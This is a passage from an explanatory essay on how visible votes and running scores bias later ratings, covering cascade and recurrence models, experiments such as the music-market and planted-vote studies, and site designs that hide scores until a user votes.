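People give extra weight to voters they believe are better informed, and in the cascade model even a small difference in accuracy can make the group less likely to choose correctly. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's signal is slightly more reliable than anyone else's. If Bob's signal disagrees with her choice, he copies her instead of tossing a coin, because her signal outweighs his. Everyone after him copies her too. The whole queue then relies on Ann's signal alone, and with signals right two times in three, its chance of settling on the correct choice drops from 71 per cent to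 barely more than 67. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ann fashion leaders. Placing her later in the queue helps a little, but cascades still form quickly unless each newcomer knows more than everyone ahead put together.

Voters also distinguish between sources on real sites. Sunder, Kim and Yorkston, in *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings*, analysed about two million ratings that 44,108 board gamers gave over ten years. The crowd's average influenced the typical rater more than friends' ratings did, but experienced raters sided with their friends when the two disagreed. Hobbyists may well consider a friend's view of a game better evidence than a stranger's. However, friends also tend to share tastes, so it is hard to isolate influence in records of this kind. Tristan Botelho's study of investment professionals, discussed in a later section, also points to deference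 among peers.

Concern for reputation also leads people to vote alike. Banerjee contrasts his own model with one by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), in which managers want to convince an employer that they are able. Able managers tend to see the same truth and therefore agree, while less able ones act on noise. A manager who isn't sure which kind she is can look able by copying the manager before her. If both are wrong, the employer may blame bad luck that would have fooled any able person.

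A voter who copies to protect her reputation gains nothing unless the people who judge her can connect her with the vote, whereas one who copies to learn will do so even under a pseudonym. In Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputation, two people are enough for harmful copying. In Banerjee's model of learning from others, two people choosing in turn do as well as they can.

### When the scoring rule rewards copying

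Sites that rank or pay forecasters give them another reason to move their forecasts toward or away from the visible consensus, and small details of the scoring decide which. Suppose a forecaster's own research suggests that a company will earn 110 cents a share, and her estimates typically miss by 10 cents. The visible consensus is 100 cents and typically misses by 5, and the two errors are unrelated. Her most accurate forecast weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, which gives 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 100 = 102 cents. If the site penalises squared error, submitting 102 instead of 110 cuts her expected penalty from 100 to 20, so she has an incentive to leave most of what she found out of her forecast.

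If the site gives her a point whenever her forecast is closer to the truth than the consensus, and her remaining uncertainty follows a bell curve, a forecast of 102 wins the point about 59 per cent of the time. A forecast of 100.2 wins it about 66 per cent of the time, because it beats the consensus whenever the company earns more than 100.1 cents. Her best chance of a point therefore comes from nearly copying the consensus, moving only slightly towards the side where she expects the result to fall, even though the rule appears to reward originality.

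A single prize for the closest forecast pushes people away from the crowd, since a forecaster near the middle is likely to be beaten by someone with a similar forecast. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Phillip Pfeifer showed that such a contest leads forecasters to exaggerate their private information. The average of the exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than the average of honest ones, because honest forecasters all rely on the information they have in common. Richard Mann and Dirk Helbing (2017) proposed paying people for being right when the majority is wrong, which preserved useful diversity in their model. Both results are theoretical and assume that people work out how they will be rewarded.

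In experiments, people copy more or less depending on what they are paid for. Angela Hung and Charles Plott (2001) repeated the urn experiment with different rewards. People relied more on their own draws when everyone earned money if the majority was right, and copied more when they earned money for matching the majority.

Franzen and Mader review the mixed effects of paying people for individual accuracy. In their own line experiment, paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered the error rate from 33 to 25 per cent. A 1996 experiment with 90 people found that a reward roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. Payment also increased agreement with the majority in online experiments where 391 people answered trivia questions while the most popular answer was displayed. Franzen and Mader call this evidence contradictory, but the difference between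 pressure and learning may explain much of the contradiction. Payment gives people a reason to resist the group on an easy task, where they already know the answer, and to follow it on a hard task, where the group's answer is often their best clue.

### Voting to correct the score

Some voters push against a score they think is wrong. A diner who would have given three stars might see that nine earlier ratings average 4.6 and give one star instead. That lowers the average to 4.2, whereas three stars would have lowered it to 4.4. She cannot bring it down to three by herself because one star is the lowest rating, which is one reason angry customers sometimes recruit others.

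Omar Besbes and Marco Scarsini modelled both responses, calling voters who overshoot in this way "compensating". *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings?* (2013), Columbia Business School's summary of their results, reports that compensating voters have a limited effect on where the average eventually settles. They also make manipulation less effective, because later voters vote against a planted score. When voters herd, a few very early reviews can push the score towards either extreme. Corrective voting can therefore leave the average nearly right even though the individual votes poorly reflect what people thought. This is a problem for a site that also publishes the spread of its ratings or sells them as data about its customers.

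In ordinary records, a one-star vote cast to correct a score looks the same as a sincere one. Researchers can identify the motive by changing scores at random and seeing which way people then vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this with comments on a news site and found that some users up-voted comments to offset an undeserved down-vote.

### What hiding the votes can block

Hiding votes until a user has voted blocks influences that reach the user through the voting page. A user who cannot see earlier votes cannot infer what earlier voters knew, start from their average, copy a respected member or exaggerate their own vote to correct the score. This protects only the blind vote, so if the site lets people revise their votes after the reveal and publishes the revised votes, all of these influences can return.

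Other influences can affect people even when the page shows no score. A forecaster whose reward depends on staying near the consensus can guess it from press reports, and an analyst worried about her reputation can guess what her colleagues will say. People often know which political answer their friends expect. A kettle's price can act as an anchor before its owner has used it. A diner who picked a restaurant from a list sorted by rating has already seen its 4.6 stars, so hiding the score when she votes won't make her forget it.

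## How early votes shape a running score

When a voter shifts her rating towards the running score she sees, that rating becomes part of the score the next voter sees. An early vote therefore affects the score both directly and through the later votes it influences. A simple model shows how much extra weight this gives early votes and how quickly it fades.

### A model of the running mean

Suppose voters arrive one at a time and see the mean of all the votes so far. Write s(k) for the rating that voter k would give if she voted blind, and m(k) for the mean after k votes. The first voter has no score to look at, so m(1) = s(1). Every later voter gives a weighted average of her own view and the score on the page:

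vote k = (1 − w)·s(k) + w·m(k − 1)

The pull, w, is 0 for someone who ignores the score and 1 for someone who copies it. For the diner who saw 4.6 stars and gave four instead of three, w was a little over 0.6.

The new mean combines k − 1 parts of the old mean with one part of the new vote, so m(k) = [(k − 1)·m(k − 1) + vote k]/k. Substituting the expression for vote k gives

m(k) = [1 − (1 − w)/k]·m(k − 1) + [(1 − w)/k]·s(k)

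In a blind vote, the kth voter's own view has a weight of 1/k in the mean. The pull of the earlier votes reduces that to (1 − w)/k and leaves the rest with the people who voted before her. The first voter's share of the mean after n votes is therefore the product of 1 − (1 − w)/k for every k from 2 to n. With w = 0.5 and five votes, that is 0.75 × 0.833 × 0.875 × 0.9, or about 49 per cent. The other four voters have about 16, 13, 11 and 10 per cent, whereas blind voting would give each of the five 20 per cent.

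| Pull (w) | First voter's share after 5 votes | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | Independent voters who would do as well as these 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 17% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 94 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 35% | 11% | 3.6% | 42 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 67% | 43% | 27% | 5 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, assuming people's own views are independent. A weak pull barely reduces this number, while a pull of 0.8 makes a hundred votes equivalent to about five independent ones. For any fixed pull below 1, however, the first voter's share shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate, and the score approaches the average that blind voting would have produced.

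That result depends on the pull staying fixed, and people may well trust a score from a hundred votes more than one from three. Suppose that each voter treats all the earlier votes as independent opinions, each as good as her own. Voter k then gives the score a weight of (k − 1)/k, and the recurrence becomes

m(k) = (1 − 1/k²)·m(k − 1) + (1/k²)·s(k)

The first voter's share is now (n + 1)/(2n), which never falls below one half. The second voter's share settles at one sixth and the third's at one twelfth, so the first three voters determine at least three quarters of the score however many others vote. Each voter is trying to be reasonable but mistakenly counts the earlier votes as separate opinions, when those votes mostly repeat the first few.

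The model leaves out several features of real rating sites. Voters must choose whole stars, some exaggerate to correct a score, and the score may affect who votes. Sites use the score to decide what people see. The model also assumes that the score influences every voter equally, which is an important simplification.

### When a score corrects itself

However people respond to the score they see, the score will rise if new votes average more than it and fall if they average less. It can settle only at a level where new votes average the same as the score. If everyone is pulled toward the displayed score to the same fixed degree, the only such level is the average of people's own views.

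Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, allow the pull to differ between people. If it is unrelated to their opinions, the score still corrects itself. If the two are related, the score settles at

average of own views − (covariance of pull and own view)/(1 − average pull)

Suppose half of a restaurant's customers would give it three stars and half would give it five, so their own views average 4. The three-star customers are unsure of themselves and have a pull of 0.8 towards the displayed score, while the five-star customers have a pull of 0.2. The score settles at 4.6, because at that level the first group's votes average 4.28 and the second group's 4.92. Adding more customers in the same proportions will not bring it down to 4. A rival restaurant that every customer would give 4.3 stars keeps a score of 4.3 and ranks lower,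 although its customers like it more on average.

This error is permanent, but it does not depend on who votes first. Early voters can have a permanent effect if the pull also depends on how far the score is from a person's own view. Suppose half the customers would give one star and half five. The score's pull on each customer is 0.2 when it is within two stars of their own view and 0.8 when it is further away, perhaps because a very different score makes them wonder whether their visit was unusual. The score can then settle at 4.2 or at 1.8, and the first customer's rating almost always determines which. The customers' own views average 3, but the score will not stay there because any small move away from 3 grows.

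Kontalexi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where opinion was strongly polarised and the running score pulled harder on people whose own views were further from it. When the same 10,000 simulated people voted in different random orders, the average ended at one of two widely separated levels. The researchers also proved that only one level is possible if the pull weakens with distance. In that case, a few early votes, honest or fraudulent, have no lasting effect, although the single level may still differ from the blind average. These results are theoretical, and experiments are needed to show which kind of pull real customers experience.

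In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) applies similar reasoning to a choice between two options. Only 15 per cent of people would choose one of the options on their own but, by accident, 95 per cent of the early choosers picked it. If newcomers go halfway between their own preferences and the crowd, 55 per cent of them will pick it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the option's share, so the next people feel less pressure to choose it. The inferior option can keep its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did.

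In Asch's line experiment, students followed a unanimous wrong majority only about 37 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent of the time when one other person had answered correctly. Because both figures are well below half, a long queue of such students would soon settle on the right line. Van de Rijt found signs of self-correction in all six of the earlier studies he reanalysed. He then ran an experiment with longer queues, and the better option eventually took the lead in every trial. But his argument covers only settings where people can see unpopular options as easily as popular ones, which excludes the many websites that sort their lists by popularity.

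Hard questions can also prevent self-correction, as van de Rijt found in later work with Vincenz Frey. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2021), they had people answer two-choice questions in turn, and only some could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. The laboratory groups had 10 to 14 members and answered 30 questions, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary by the European University Institute. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the session counts in the study's appendix add up to 179 correct majorities out of 200 without visible votes and 160 out of 200 with them. Individuals, however, were right more often when they could see earlier votes.

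In a second experiment, held online, up to 100 people answered each question. Early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but wrong majorities on difficult questions persisted. The appendix gives a theoretical explanation. At one moderately high strength of influence, if 30 per cent of people would get a question wrong on their own, the group always ends with nearly everyone right. If 40 per cent would get it wrong on their own, the group can end with either nearly everyone right or only 19 per cent right.

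Visible votes may help on questions that most people get wrong. A large crowd voting independently will almost certainly get these questions wrong, so a chance run of correct early votes can only improve the result. Online groups of 100 reached a correct majority 30 per cent of the time with visible votes and 9 per cent without. The laboratory groups showed a similar but statistically weaker difference, and online groups of 15 showed none. The researchers had designed the experiments for easier questions, so they had few of these harder ones.

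### Eight parallel music markets

Researchers cannot score matters of taste as right or wrong, but they can run the same market several times and see whether the same products win. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

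Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these participants into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Each world had about 700 members, according to the study's supporting material. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar people, only chance and its consequences could make a song succeed in one and fail in another.

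The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, every participant saw the songs in a different random order on a grid, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second, participants who saw the counts also saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The table gives the results as reported in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the data. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all.

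| Version | Inequality, no counts | Inequality, counts visible | Average gap in a song's market share between two groups, no counts | Same gap, counts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order on a grid | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

An average song had a market share of 2.1 per cent, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between two worlds is large. Quality still had some effect. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

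In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed some people inverted download counts, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt reanalysed these data too and found that the better songs were already regaining ground when the trials stopped. But a market can correct its largest errors without settling on a single ranking. Krumme and colleagues simulated the sorted version for 100,000 listens, about forty times as many as each world had in the experiment. The gap between worlds shrank by only about a third, whereas it almost vanished without visible counts.

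### The number and the place on the list

In the sorted list, popular songs had higher download counts and were also easier to find. Hiding the counts removes only the first advantage, because a song at the top of a list will attract more listeners even if nobody knows why it is there.

Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected which songs people opened but had no direct effect on whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their evidence is indirect. It comes from a simulation in which the count and the song's position influence only the choice of what to play, and which produced about as much inequality as the real experiment. If they are right, seeing the counts did not change the teenagers' taste in music.

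Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separately measured the effects of a story's position and its visible vote count. They paid online workers to recommend stories from a list of 100 science articles. One group saw the stories in random order without vote counts, which let the researchers estimate how appealing each story was and how much attention each position received. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. Other groups saw vote counts, with the stories either in a fixed order or sorted by most recent recommendation.

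After allowing for content and position, stories with the highest vote counts received about twice as many votes as those with the lowest. The most appealing quarter of stories was about three times as appealing as the least appealing quarter, and the most visible quarter of positions was about four times as visible as the least visible quarter. The researchers conclude that the count had about half as much effect as content or position. The figure for the highest counts is imprecise because participants saw such stories only 165 times, compared with more than 76,000 times for stories with the lowest counts.

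Unlike the music study, this one found that seeing the counts also changed people's judgement of what they had examined. People who had opened a story's full text recommended it 50 per cent of the time without counts and 66 per cent of the time with them. The difference between the studies may be due to the task, since listeners were choosing songs for themselves, whereas the workers were recommending articles to others, for which other people's opinions are more relevant. The workers also made less effort when they saw counts. Those who opened any full articles opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 without counts. Yet the final votes matched the stories' appeal about as well with counts as without, so the counts seem to have saved effort without making the ranking worse. The order of the list had a larger effect on how well votes matched appeal. Without counts, the correlation between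 the two was 0.77 when recently recommended stories moved to the top and 0.45 when the order never changed.

### One false vote on a live site

Researchers have also planted votes on working sites. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site. They randomly gave some new comments a false up-vote and others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The next person to view a comment was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote it if it had a false up-vote than if it had been left alone, and comments with a false up-vote ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average.

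Comments given a false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but even more up-votes. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of such research, their final scores were slightly higher than those of untouched comments, by a margin that could be chance. Some readers evidently followed the false vote, while others voted to counter it. Dizikes reports that the effect of up-votes appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

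The effect of false votes was at least partly a change of opinion, according to *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor's (2013) summary of his team's work. The team followed the same users over time to test whether false votes drew in more enthusiastic voters. They found little sign that the votes attracted a different kind of voter, but the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users.

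The site listed comments by time, not score, as Glenski and Weninger point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). The false vote therefore changed the number beside a comment but not its place on the page. Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, a discussion site where votes also determine the order. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program gave one random up-vote or down-vote to some of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and left others as controls.

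| One false vote | Effect on the average final score |
|---|---|
| Up-vote on a news-site comment | +25% |
| Down-vote on a news-site comment | No significant change |
| Up-vote on a Reddit post | +11% |
| Down-vote on a Reddit post | −5% |
| Up-vote on a Reddit comment | No significant change |
| Down-vote on a Reddit comment | −37% |

Reddit users did not correct the scores of down-voted comments. One likely reason is that many of them never saw the comments, since Reddit shows only the top 200 in a thread by default, and a single down-vote may push a new comment out of sight. Glenski and Weninger also attribute the rise in posts' scores largely to visibility, but they did not record where each item appeared, so they could not test this directly. If they are right, hiding scores on such a site while still sorting by votes would leave much of the effect in place.

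### The same beers on two sites

Researchers can study the effect of early votes without planting any if chance supplies a suitable comparison. In *When Sheep Shop*, Lederrey and West (2018) compared ratings of the same beers on two sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. They looked for beers whose first rating was in the top 15 per cent of first ratings on one site and the bottom 15 per cent on the other. Because the beer was the same, any later difference between its ratings on the two sites might be the result of the high or low first rating.

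The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site with the good start. Among beers with at least 20 ratings on each site, the long-run average was still 0.28 standard deviations higher there. When beers were ranked by their second rating, a beer placed on average above 61 per cent of the group on the site with the good start and above 43 per cent on the other.

The study's weakness is that the two sites have different users, who may genuinely disagree about some beers. About 74 per cent of BeerAdvocate's users were American, compared with 38 per cent of RateBeer's. The researchers checked whether either site tended to give the higher first rating to particular beer styles or countries, and found that the split was close to even for the most common ones. But the group with the most extreme contrast contained only about 230 beers, too few for a detailed check. For instance,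 eight of its ten American double IPAs received their higher first rating on BeerAdvocate.

The recurrence gives another reason to suspect that some real disagreement remains. If first ratings follow roughly the same bell curve as the rest, those in the extreme group were at least two standard deviations apart. A gap of half a standard deviation in the second rating then implies a pull of at most one quarter. With that pull, the gap should have shrunk to about 0.2 standard deviations by the fifth rating, as other votes diluted the first. The actual gap was 0.36 for beers that started well on BeerAdvocate and 0.29 for those that started well on RateBeer. Perhaps people also read the first reviews individually, or perhaps the two sites' users really differed about these beers, in which case the true effect of a lucky start would be smaller than the headline figures.

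Lederrey and West suggest hiding a product's ratings until it has ten. In the model with a pull of 0.5, this would cut the first voter's share of the score after 100 votes from 11 per cent to 3 per cent.

### How few planted ratings are enough

Anyone who wants to cheat can exploit the extra weight of early votes. Suppose every honest customer would give a product three stars, and the pull is 0.5. If the seller plants one five-star rating before anyone else votes, the score is still 3.23 after 100 votes. If the seller plants it eleventh instead, the score is 3.06. To reach 3.5 after 100 votes, the seller needs to plant six five-star ratings at the start, compared with 25 if everyone voted without seeing earlier ratings.

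If a score can settle at more than one level, a single planted rating may determine which one it reaches. In the example of the restaurant with sharply divided customers, a false five-star first rating will almost always lead the score to settle at 4.2, when an honest one-star rating would have led it to 1.8.

False ratings can also do harm without changing any honest person's opinion. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated a site with 50 products where users rate honestly but tend to choose products with high displayed averages. A single malicious reviewer gave the worst product the highest possible rating and the best product the lowest. These two ratings did most damage when the products had no earlier reviews, much less when each product already had two honest reviews, and almost none when each had five or ten. A reviewer who gave false ratings to many products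 did less harm than one who gave only two, because the extra false ratings partly evened out the score differences that steer users' choices.

The simulated site became more robust when some users deliberately looked at products with low averages. Having one user in ten do this gave most of the available protection. It worked better at stopping the worst product from rising than at bringing the best one back, because someone has to find a product again once it has dropped out of sight. The honest users in this simulation never adjusted their ratings towards the score, so the results leave out the herding described by the recurrence. On a site where the score influences both what people choose and how they rate it, five honest reviews might not be enough.

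## Ways to hide votes until a judgement is recorded

Hiding the running score until a user has voted reduces the influence of early votes on later ones. The size of the reduction depends on what else the page shows, what happens after the score is revealed, and how easily users can see the score before voting.

### One vote from start to finish

Suppose a board-game club asks its members to rate a new game out of ten in an online poll, and Dana opens it after 20 others have voted. The page could show her the average score, the number of votes, each person's vote, the voters' names and their comments. The organiser has to decide separately whether to hide each of these until she has voted.

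The number of votes on a ten-point scale doesn't show whether people liked the game, but where the only button is an up-vote, the number of votes is the score. Polls on the social network X show the total number of votes from the start but the results only after a user has voted. Slido, a service for live polls at meetings, lets the host hide both the vote counter and the results (Slido, *Hide the vote counter in polls*, 2020).

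Dana can tell roughly how someone voted from a comment such as "dull after two plays". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, therefore withholds both comments and scores when experts review grant applications. According to NIH's *Submit Phase*, reviewers at first see only their own critiques and scores, so that they begin with "independently developed opinions".

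Showing voters' names can affect how people vote, even if the names appear only after the vote. By default, polls in the forum software Discourse let anyone who can see the results also see how each person voted, according to Discourse's *Creating and managing polls*. Dana may vote without seeing the results and still worry about what the club's chairman will think of her vote. *Showing poll results upfront on Twitter* (2020), a blog post, gives the example of a boss who asks staff to choose between two designs when they already know his favourite. Hiding the results would not help the staff vote independently, but hiding their names might. The forum software Khoros can keep voters anonymous.

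Next, the organiser decides what counts as voting. Dana needs only one click to see the results, while a reviewer of scientific papers has to write a report first. HotCRP, a program for running conferences, can show other people's reviews of a paper only to those who have completed their own. People do click on polls just to see the results, but a reviewer is unlikely to spend an afternoon writing a report just to see what colleagues said.

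After the reveal, the site either locks Dana's vote or lets her change it. X accepts one vote per person, so its totals count only first votes, while Khoros lets the organiser decide whether people can change their votes. If Dana gave the game four, sees an average of eight and changes her vote to six, the average will include the six instead of the four, and her blind vote will be lost unless the site has kept a copy.

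The organiser can also spoil the data by changing the rule while the poll is open. *Hide poll results* (2022), from the group decision tool Loomio, says that organisers can change the setting at any time after creating a poll. If they switch from hidden to visible results partway through, the total mixes blind votes with influenced ones. Discourse prevents this by clearing a poll's votes when the poll is edited. Some organisers dislike losing the votes, and one admitted altering the database to avoid it.

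### What unlocks the votes

Dana's own vote unlocked the results for her, but a site can use other triggers.

| What unlocks the votes | Who votes blind | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own vote | Everyone, unless they find a way round | People may vote only to look |
| A set number of votes | The first few voters | Everyone after them sees the score |
| A set time | Those who vote before it runs out | Most votes may come later |
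| Everyone's submission | The whole group | One slow person delays the rest |
| The user's own choice | Those who choose to | Users who want to look still do |

Showing users the other votes as soon as they have cast their own suits sites where people arrive over months, because nobody has to wait for anyone else. Several peer-review programs offer this, including HotCRP, ConfTool and Microsoft's CMT. The settings can be easy to confuse. Microsoft CMT's *CHAIR HOW-TO* describes one that shows other reviews only to people who have submitted their own, and another, meant for use after reviewing has ended, that would expose the reviews if a chair switched it on too early. Some people should be exempt, such as metareviewers, whose job is to weigh the other reviews. HotCRP's *Chair's guide* says they can read all the reviews before writing.

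A site can hide an item's score until it has a set number of votes. Later voters still see the score before they vote, but it is more reliable than one person's opinion. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by one star, a score based on four blind ratings is typically off by half a star, and one based on ten by about a third of a star. One investment platform withheld its average until an item had four ratings.

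A small group whose members are all available can hide the votes until everyone has voted. Software teams do this in planning poker, a way of estimating how much work a task will take. Each person privately chooses a numbered card, and everyone turns the cards over together. Those with the highest and lowest numbers explain their reasoning, and the team chooses again until the estimates are close. The procedure resembles Delphi, except that everyone can see who chose which card, so after the first round a junior programmer may copy the lead developer's estimate.

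A presenter running a live poll in a lecture hall can also keep the results off the screen until people have answered. Mentimeter, a polling service, recommends hiding results on sensitive topics and where quick answers might influence slower ones.

A deadline keeps a missing voter from holding up the group. NIH reviewers must file by a set date, usually a few days before their committee meets, and can then read one another's critiques. According to NIH's *IAR Meeting Phases* (2017), the official in charge can block a late reviewer from reading the other critiques of an application until they submit their own. Similarly, Airbnb publishes the host's and guest's reviews once both are in or when the time for writing them runs out.

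Withholding results from everyone until voting closes also prevents leaks. If Dana could see the average after voting, she could tell a friend who has not voted yet. But early voters must wait, perhaps for weeks, and some will never come back to look. The method doesn't work for product pages, because they have no closing date.

A site can let users choose whether to see other people's judgements, as the forecasting site Metaculus has done with an option to hide the community's forecast. This suits people who want to practise without being influenced by others. It does less to improve the aggregate, because the people most inclined to follow others may be the least likely to turn the option on.

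### Reddit's delay

Since 2013, Reddit has let the volunteer moderators of each subreddit, or topic forum, hide the score of every new comment for between one minute and one day. Readers can still vote on the comment while its score is hidden. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) examined 226 subreddits about software and data science and found that 34 used the setting. The median delay was one hour, and busier subreddits tended to choose shorter delays.

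Hiding scores for an hour may not cover many of the votes. Nearly half of all comments appeared within an hour of the original post and 88 per cent within a day. Reddit does not release the times of votes, but on other sites voting continues long after commenting slows down. Users could also still sort comments by score while the numbers were hidden, and so see which had higher scores.

Tausczik and Cupani matched the 34 subreddits with 34 similar ones that left scores visible and compared the discussions over five and a half months.

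| Average for each post | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies containing links | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor replies | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of computer code in replies | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The last three rows cover only posts that received a reply. The researchers suggest that visible scores discourage people from joining in, because they expect little attention, but also reward effort, such as writing out code. They had also predicted that hiding scores would draw attention away from the earliest comments and lengthen discussions, but found little or no sign of this. That is unsurprising if the comments were still sorted by score.

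Moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the comparison cannot establish what caused the differences. Before matching, subreddits that hid scores had about twice as many moderators as the others. The study counted a reply as "poor" if moderators had deleted it or if its score was zero or less, so stricter moderation might explain part of the difference in poor replies. The study also measured what people wrote, not whether their votes had become better indicators of quality.

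### Hacker News's hidden points

Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, shows users the points on their own comments but never those on anyone else's, even after they vote. Its founder, Paul Graham, hid the points for reasons other than independent voting. Around 2010, in a thread with a user called Brushfire, he proposed the change as a remedy for hostile down-voting, and said the hard part would be finding other ways to lead readers to the comments that interested them. In *Poll* (2011), posted under his username, pg, after the change, he explained that he had wanted to stop people trying to score points off one another. He thought it had worked to some extent, "but at a cost in other areas". The option to show points received 2,376 votes and the option to hide them 1,772.

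Hiding the scores mainly hurt readers. Several users said that they could no longer skim a thread of two hundred comments for the best dozen. The following month, users argued about it again in the comments on *Want Hacker News Comment Scores Back?* (HNPoints, 2011), which announced a browser add-on that restored the scores. One wanted scores most on specialised subjects, where he could not judge a comment himself. Another answered that five people will readily up-vote nonsense if it sounds authoritative. Both could be right, since a score helps a reader who knows less than the voters but misleads one who wrongly assumes that the voters knew the subject.

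Newcomers could also no longer see which comments the community valued, although they could still see their own points and the site still faded comments with many down-votes. Some users began writing replies that said only that they agreed, because other readers could not see up-votes.

Hiding the points also changed how people voted. One user had up-voted good comments only when their scores were low. Another began down-voting comments that he would once have left alone because he could see that others had already down-voted them. Both had been voting to bring the total to a level they thought fair. With the total hidden, they could only record whether they liked the comment. This makes each vote more independent, but the total still grows with the size of the audience, so a mediocre comment in a popular thread can outscore an excellent one elsewhere. Some users thought that the top scores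 had risen after the change, but they gave no figures.

Users suggested compromises such as a coloured dot for comments with many points, or broad score ranges instead of exact scores. These would help readers find good comments, but they would also show the next voter which comments were popular.

### Counting blind votes, revised votes or both

If people can change their votes after the reveal, the site has to choose which votes to count. Suppose five programmers estimate how many days a task will take, and their blind estimates are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 15, with a median of 5. The programmer who said 15 explains that the team must first move an old database, and the estimates become 12, 13, 13, 14 and 15, with a median of 13. The revised median is much better if she is right and the job takes 14 days, but the blind median is exactly right if someone has already moved the database and the job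 takes 5 days.

If a site counts only blind votes, people can't use what they learn from a better-informed voter. The site also keeps accidental votes and, in the case of a site such as Estimize, forecasts that later news has made obsolete. Counting only revised votes lets everyone benefit from the informed voter's knowledge, but it brings back the influences that hiding votes had kept out. People also have little reason to think hard about a blind vote that they can replace a moment later.

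NIH uses both blind and revised scores. At least three reviewers give each application a preliminary score before the meeting, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological research. They cannot change these scores after reading one another's critiques, so they cannot submit a placeholder and correct it later. The preliminary scores help the committee choose which applications to discuss. After the discussion, every committee member without a conflict of interest gives a final score, including those who did not review the application beforehand. *Criterion Scoring*, an archived guide to the system, explains that the published result is the mean of the final scores multiplied by ten. The final scores therefore determine how the discussed applications rank.

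Storing both kinds of vote, instead of overwriting the blind ones, also lets a site check which were more accurate if the true answer eventually becomes known. The programmers could compare the two medians with the time each task took and, after fifty tasks, learn whether their discussions help. However, the site has to tell users clearly which vote counts, and score or reward the blind vote too if it wants people to take that vote seriously.

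### Showing reasons without numbers

People can also learn from one another's evidence before they see one another's conclusions. In a 2019 forecasting experiment, a researcher picked ten claims from a book on the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters predicted how credible she would find each one after studying it. They also wrote comments giving their reasons and sources. Before she began work on eight of the claims, the organisers removed all estimates and general opinions from these comments, leaving the facts, sources and models.

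One claim was that pre-industrial Britain had a more favourable legal climate for industry than continental Europe. A forecaster had written that this was probably true, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the monarch's power and strengthened the merchants. The researcher read the part about the two events but not the verdict. After six hours of work on the eight claims, she recorded her estimates. She then saw everyone's full comments and predictions and could revise her estimates, but she changed none of them.

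This could mean that the edited comments had already given her everything useful, or that she was reluctant to revise an answer she had just worked out. The experiment had no comparison group that received the unedited comments, so its results fit either explanation. Removing the numbers did not make her judgement independent, because people who believe a claim tend to cite facts in its favour, and a reader can guess their verdict from the facts they choose. The organisers acknowledged that her access to the comments might bias the results by making the forecasters' predictions come true. Editing comments by hand would be too slow for most websites, but a site could ask for reasons and ratings in separate boxes and show the reasons first.

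### Ways round the rule

The easiest way to see a hidden score is to cast a vote without making a judgement. When a Hacker News user proposed showing a comment's points to those who had voted on it, another objected that people would vote just to see the number. Some users of other forums have admitted voting at random in polls to see the results.

Throwaway votes, cast only to see the results, distort a total in predictable ways. If 80 people give a restaurant an average of 4.6 stars and 20 others pick a rating at random, the average falls to about 4.3. If 70 per cent of 80 genuine voters choose the first of two options and 20 others automatically tap the first one, that option's share rises to 76 per cent.

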